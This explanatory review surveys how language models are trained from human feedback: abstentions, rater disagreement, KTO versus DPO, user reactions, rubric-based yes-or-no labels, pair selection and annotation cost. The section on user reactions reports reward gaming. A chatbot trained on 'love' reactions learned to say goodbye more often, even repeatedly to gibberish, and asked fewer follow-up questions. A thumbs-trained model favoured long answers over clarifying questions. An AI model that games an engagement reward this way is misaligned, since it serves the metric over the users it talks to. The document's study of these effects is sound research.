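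The learner can also use the teacher's abstentions to find the cutoff. It repeatedly asks about the dates one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the range. If she abstains clearly more often at the middle date than at the first, the learner can rule out the first quarter of the range. This works even if her labels are no better than random guesses. But if she abstains equally often everywhere near the cutoff, the learner can't use her abstentions to locate it and has to rely on her noisy labels.

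Letting the teacher abstain can also introduce errors. Yan and colleagues assume that she abstains at least as often on examples closer to the cutoff as on those farther away. Someone who has seen no films from the 1930s will abstain on all of them, and the learner may conclude that her taste changes there. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) avoids this assumption by estimating from each teacher's answers which examples she tends to skip, and takes this into account when choosing questions.

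### Disagreement that isn't error

People often disagree about which language-model answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments in two datasets of human preferences. People preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, excluding cases with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, allowing several per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. Many other disagreements came from vague prompts or differences in taste.

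Disagreement between people doesn't show whether each person has a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which the same person rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the rate was 35.7%, but some of those pairs contained requests that differed in harmfulness. For pairs with the same meaning, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

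Such inconsistency would average out if it were random, but in PluriHarms the less consistent raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. These results don't show that the consistent raters were right. Part of the difference may also come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

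Comparisons can also create disagreement by making people choose between two answers when they would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers and was judged by three people. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. For example, the country's independence can be dated to 1957 or 1963, depending on whether one means Malaya or the larger federation. But people accepted 65% of all answers, and independent random choices at that rate would produce about the same result, 80%. The reasons people gave are better evidence of real differences in outlook.

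Better-qualified teachers may also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts who rated the safety of mental-health answers to their different professional frameworks. Asking each person the same question again can separate stable views from passing ones, but a stable view may still be wrong, like the preference for longer answers. It may also reflect a different reading of the question, since one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting.

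Noise correction can do harm when the disagreement is about values. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scores the short answer 0.4 points higher, which reproduces the split. A model that assumes 40% of labels are flipped instead treats every preference for a long answer as a mistake, and more data strengthens the false result that everyone wants short answers.

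Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often scored one answer above another by about as much when people disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual judgment. The researchers therefore trained models that predict a range of rewards for each answer, to reflect how differently people may judge it. These models were better at distinguishing pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed about, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

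## When is a yes-or-no signal good enough for training language models?

In several tests, language models trained on yes-or-no labels did about as well as models trained on comparisons, but the labels came from comparisons or from programs that checked the answers. Thumbs-up ratings from users cost developers almost nothing, but they are rare and biased. When developers pay people to rate long answers, richer feedback may cost little more, because raters spend most of their time reading.

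### Learning without pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt and a person who has compared them. A chatbot normally gives one answer, and the user may press thumbs up or thumbs down, or give no rating. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method for single answers labeled desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

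Let r be the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. With equal weights for both labels, the training loss is

- 1 − S(c(r − z)) for a desirable answer
- 1 − S(c(z − r)) for an undesirable answer

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), z is the reference point, and c is a constant, usually about 0.1. Training raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones. The reference point measures how far the model has moved from its starting point overall. If the model raises r for a desirable answer by making crude changes, z rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what makes the answer desirable.

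Calculating the reference point z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), this estimate introduces bias, and a later method called BCO reduces that bias by calculating the reference point from contrasting answers in the batch.

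KTO gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. With c at 0.1, if r is 30 below the reference point for an answer labeled desirable, the label gets only 18% of the maximum weight. In a comparable case, DPO would give 95% of its maximum. KTO's low weighting protects the model from wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make the model ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. They expect DPO to do better when preferences contain few errors and contradictions.

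### What the tests against DPO measure

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they split each human preference into two labels, calling the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. When the models had first learned from examples of good answers, KTO did about as well as DPO. Without that step, KTO did significantly better on two of the Llama models. In another test, which used preferences from a language model, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and DPO scored 40.0%.

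KTO also worked when the researchers split up the pairs of answers. A KTO model trained on one labeled answer per prompt used 72% less data than a DPO model, yet it beat reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly four points, so the two may be equally good. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers and gave the rest more weight.

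These results don't show how much a model would learn from labels that people give directly. A teacher who compares two answers has seen both, so a label made from her choice contains some of the information in the comparison. The label can also be wrong even when her choice is right, because the worse of two good answers gets labeled undesirable.

Much of KTO's advantage seems to come from its loss function. When the researchers kept the yes-or-no labels but used a logarithmic loss like DPO's, the score on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 42.5%, close to DPO's 40.0%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for KTO's loss function than for yes-or-no labels.

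Later tests mostly found small differences between KTO and DPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with both methods on the same pool of programs, which had passed or failed automatic tests. The results differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on seven measures. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports average scores across four models of 8.78 for KTO and 9.05 for DPO on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. Three of the models differed by 0.1 points or less, but Mistral scored 7.9 with KTO and 8.9 with DPO, so KTO can do much worse than DPO on a particular model.

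*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applied a version of KTO to a model that doesn't write its text from left to right. The trained model beat the original 65.9% of the time on one set of prompts, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on about 350,000 pairs. But the two models learned from different data, so the feedback format may not explain the difference.

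*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) points out that even with unlimited labels, KTO reaches the right result only if prospect theory correctly describes people's judgments. DPO depends on the Bradley–Terry model in the same way.

### Reactions from real users

Users' reactions are the cheapest yes-or-no signal, but a service needs many users to collect enough of them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the heart-shaped "love" reaction, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Their training set contained 100,000 such reactions, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at that rate. A missing reaction provides little evidence about an answer's quality, since the user may still have liked it.

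The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users would react with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. It was therefore good at predicting which version would get the most hearts.

The predicted heart reaction worked less well as a training target. Han and colleagues added it to rewards for helpfulness and safety, first with a small weight and then with one three times as large. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, hearts increased by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one, from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

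The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

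*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in Meta's social chatbots. Users tended to give a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it, so a model trained on thumbs favored long answers over questions. The share of positive reactions also varied with the kind of conversation, so the model could predict a thumbs up by recognizing, for example, a romantic role-play. It also relied on signs of satisfaction in earlier messages instead of judging the latest one.

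A comparison avoids the last two problems because both answers follow the same conversation, so anything that makes users happier with both cancels out. With single labels, the learner has to separate the quality of the answer from the mood of the conversation, and collecting more of these labels won't separate them. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. They used thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels only as an additional score for ranking sampled answers, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

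### Many narrow questions

A developer can get more information from yes-or-no answers by asking several precise questions about the same text. The question "Is this a good answer?" combines accuracy, clarity and everything else in one judgment. With a rubric or checklist, raters judge each quality separately by answering questions such as "Does it contain incorrect information?" and "Does it repeat itself?" Ten questions allow 1,024 patterns of answers, though the answers will be correlated if accurate texts also tend to be clear.

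*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of rubric. Earlier safety systems had a language model check answers against about ten fixed criteria, such as whether a refusal contained a brief apology. Other systems let a language model write its own criteria before grading. The paper's own format, binary flexible feedback, records whether an answer to a prompt satisfies a given principle, which can be anything stated in words.

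They didn't ask people these questions directly. They started from a dataset in which more than 7,000 people had written comments on pairs of answers to about 41,000 prompts, and processed the comments as follows:

1. A language model extracts principles from each comment, such as "clarity: yes", and quotes the words that support them.
2. A program rejects principles whose quotation doesn't match the comment.
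3. The researchers drop principles that an answer only partly satisfies, which were 13.8% of the total.
4. They keep a principle only if the other people who commented on the same answer mentioned a similar one.

The last step reduced about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that meant the same. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of cases.

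Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to answer "yes" or "no" for any principle. The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", so it has a natural zero, which rewards learned from comparisons lack. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons of the same answers. JudgeBench, like RM-Bench, mainly tests whether a reward model recognizes the correct answer.

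| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (Bradley–Terry) | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| One yes-or-no question, about helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many principles, always tested on accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles, suited to each kind of test | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Training on yes-or-no answers to a single question about helpfulness worked slightly better than training on comparisons. Training on many principles helped further, but on JudgeBench most of the gain appeared only when the researchers chose a suitable principle for each kind of test. That choice gives the model a hint that the Bradley–Terry model, which learns from comparisons, doesn't get. The advantage is still useful if developers know what they want to measure. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the version with suitable principles scored 80.5% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 64.2%, though the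 Bradley–Terry model did better on the easiest part.

A new benchmark has 487 cases about qualities such as clarity and relevance, which people labeled yes or no. The scores on it were 91.6% and 89.5%, a difference of about ten cases.

Training with binary flexible feedback raised a language model's score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. But only the reward model for binary flexible feedback could reason in writing before it answered, so the feedback format may account for only part of the difference.

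The yes-or-no labels in this project also took a lot of work to produce. People wrote up to 250 words about each answer, and the consensus filter discarded more than 90% of what the language model extracted from those comments. The results support using yes-or-no principles to learn from written feedback, but they don't show how well a reward model would learn if people only ticked boxes.

### Choosing better pairs

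Developers who keep the A-or-B format may still need fewer labels if they choose carefully which pairs to ask about. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested one way to choose pairs, Swiss InfoGain, in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. In a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess, each round matches players with similar scores. Swiss InfoGain estimates the probability p that one item will beat another and favors pairs with a high p(1 − p), whose results are hardest to predict.

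The researchers compared the methods on 100 items with known values, using a simulated teacher that made random errors and sometimes declared a tie. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to produce better estimates, so the researchers report a saving of about 86%. The exact saving is uncertain because the paper gives a figure of around 550 comparisons for most methods, apparently including Swiss InfoGain, in another experiment.

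Choosing pairs with unpredictable outcomes can't explain most of the reported sevenfold saving. The simulated values had a standard deviation of 200 points, on a scale where the researchers say a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. With that spread, random pairs have an average Fisher information of about 0.17. Perfectly matched pairs have the maximum, 0.25, so they would give only about 1.5 times as much information per answer.

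Swiss InfoGain also needs the answers from one round before it can choose the next pairs, and people may take longer to judge items that are nearly equal. The simulation scored a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a more demanding test by training a reward model and a language model on the pairs each method selects, but a language model replaces the human teacher.

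### What a minute of work buys

To compare formats fairly, a developer has to count the teacher's time as well as her answers. If a share η of answers come out reversed at random, each is worth about (1 − 2η)² of an error-free answer when the options are evenly matched. If an answer takes t seconds, an hour of work is therefore worth

(3,600 / t) · (1 − 2η)²

error-free answers. The times and error rates in the table are assumptions chosen for illustration. A label requires the teacher to read one answer and a comparison two, while the checklist adds 25 seconds to the time for a label.

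| Format | Assumed time | Assumed error rate | Answers per hour | Equivalent error-free answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | 30 s | 20% | 120 | 43 |
| Comparison | 60 s | 10% | 60 | 38 |
| Checklist of six questions | 55 s | 20% per question | 393 | 141 |

Labels are slightly better than comparisons here, although they are wrong twice as often. Comparisons would be better if fewer than about 8% of them were wrong. But if fewer than about 15% of labels were wrong, comparisons that took twice as long would be worse even if they were never wrong. Comparisons can still be the better choice when a task takes little reading, as in the crowd tasks where people compared faster than they scored.

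The checklist does best because the teacher reads the text only once to answer all six questions. This result assumes that the questions measure different things and that the developer cares about all of them. If the teacher forms one overall impression and answers every question from it, the checklist is equivalent to only about 24 error-free answers an hour, fewer than the plain label provides. The calculation also treats an error-free label and an error-free comparison as equally useful, but their relative usefulness depends on whether the developer needs to know if an answer is good or which of two is better.

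In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project with fewer than 20 trained annotators, each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $10,000 to $70,000.

Developers can also save time by having fewer people judge each pair. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge every pair, then trained one reward model on a randomly chosen judgment for each pair and another only on pairs where all three agreed. On new pairs with unanimous judgments, both models were about 71% accurate, up from 67% before training. One judgment per pair was enough for training, but the researchers could detect the improvement only by testing on unanimous pairs.

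### Marking the parts of an answer

Few studies compare feedback formats at equal annotation cost. The closest is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), in which people marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked the reasons. The paper cites Wu et al. (2023) as an example of using such labels to reward separate parts and aspects of an answer. Its method instead has the language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and trains it to prefer each new version to the one before.

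Four annotators read pairs of long answers based on source documents. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. Also marking passages in both answers raised the average to 455 seconds, or 9% longer. People disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, so one pair of answers could yield about ten training pairs instead of one.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on each kind of data. Human judges then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The model trained on rewritten passages scored 1634 and the one trained on A-or-B choices scored 1465, so the first should win about 73% of the time. Because there were few judgments, the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points.

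The extra training pairs explain little of the gain. When the researchers used as many rewritten pairs as A-or-B pairs, the score was still 1620. The gain more likely comes from each rewrite fixing a known fault, whereas two independently written answers usually differ in many ways. The method therefore depends on a language model that can repair what people mark. It also uses one person's marks at a time, and the annotators almost never marked the same passages. The researchers think this is because people leave out faults they would accept if someone pointed them out, but didn't ask the annotators whether they agreed with one another's marks.
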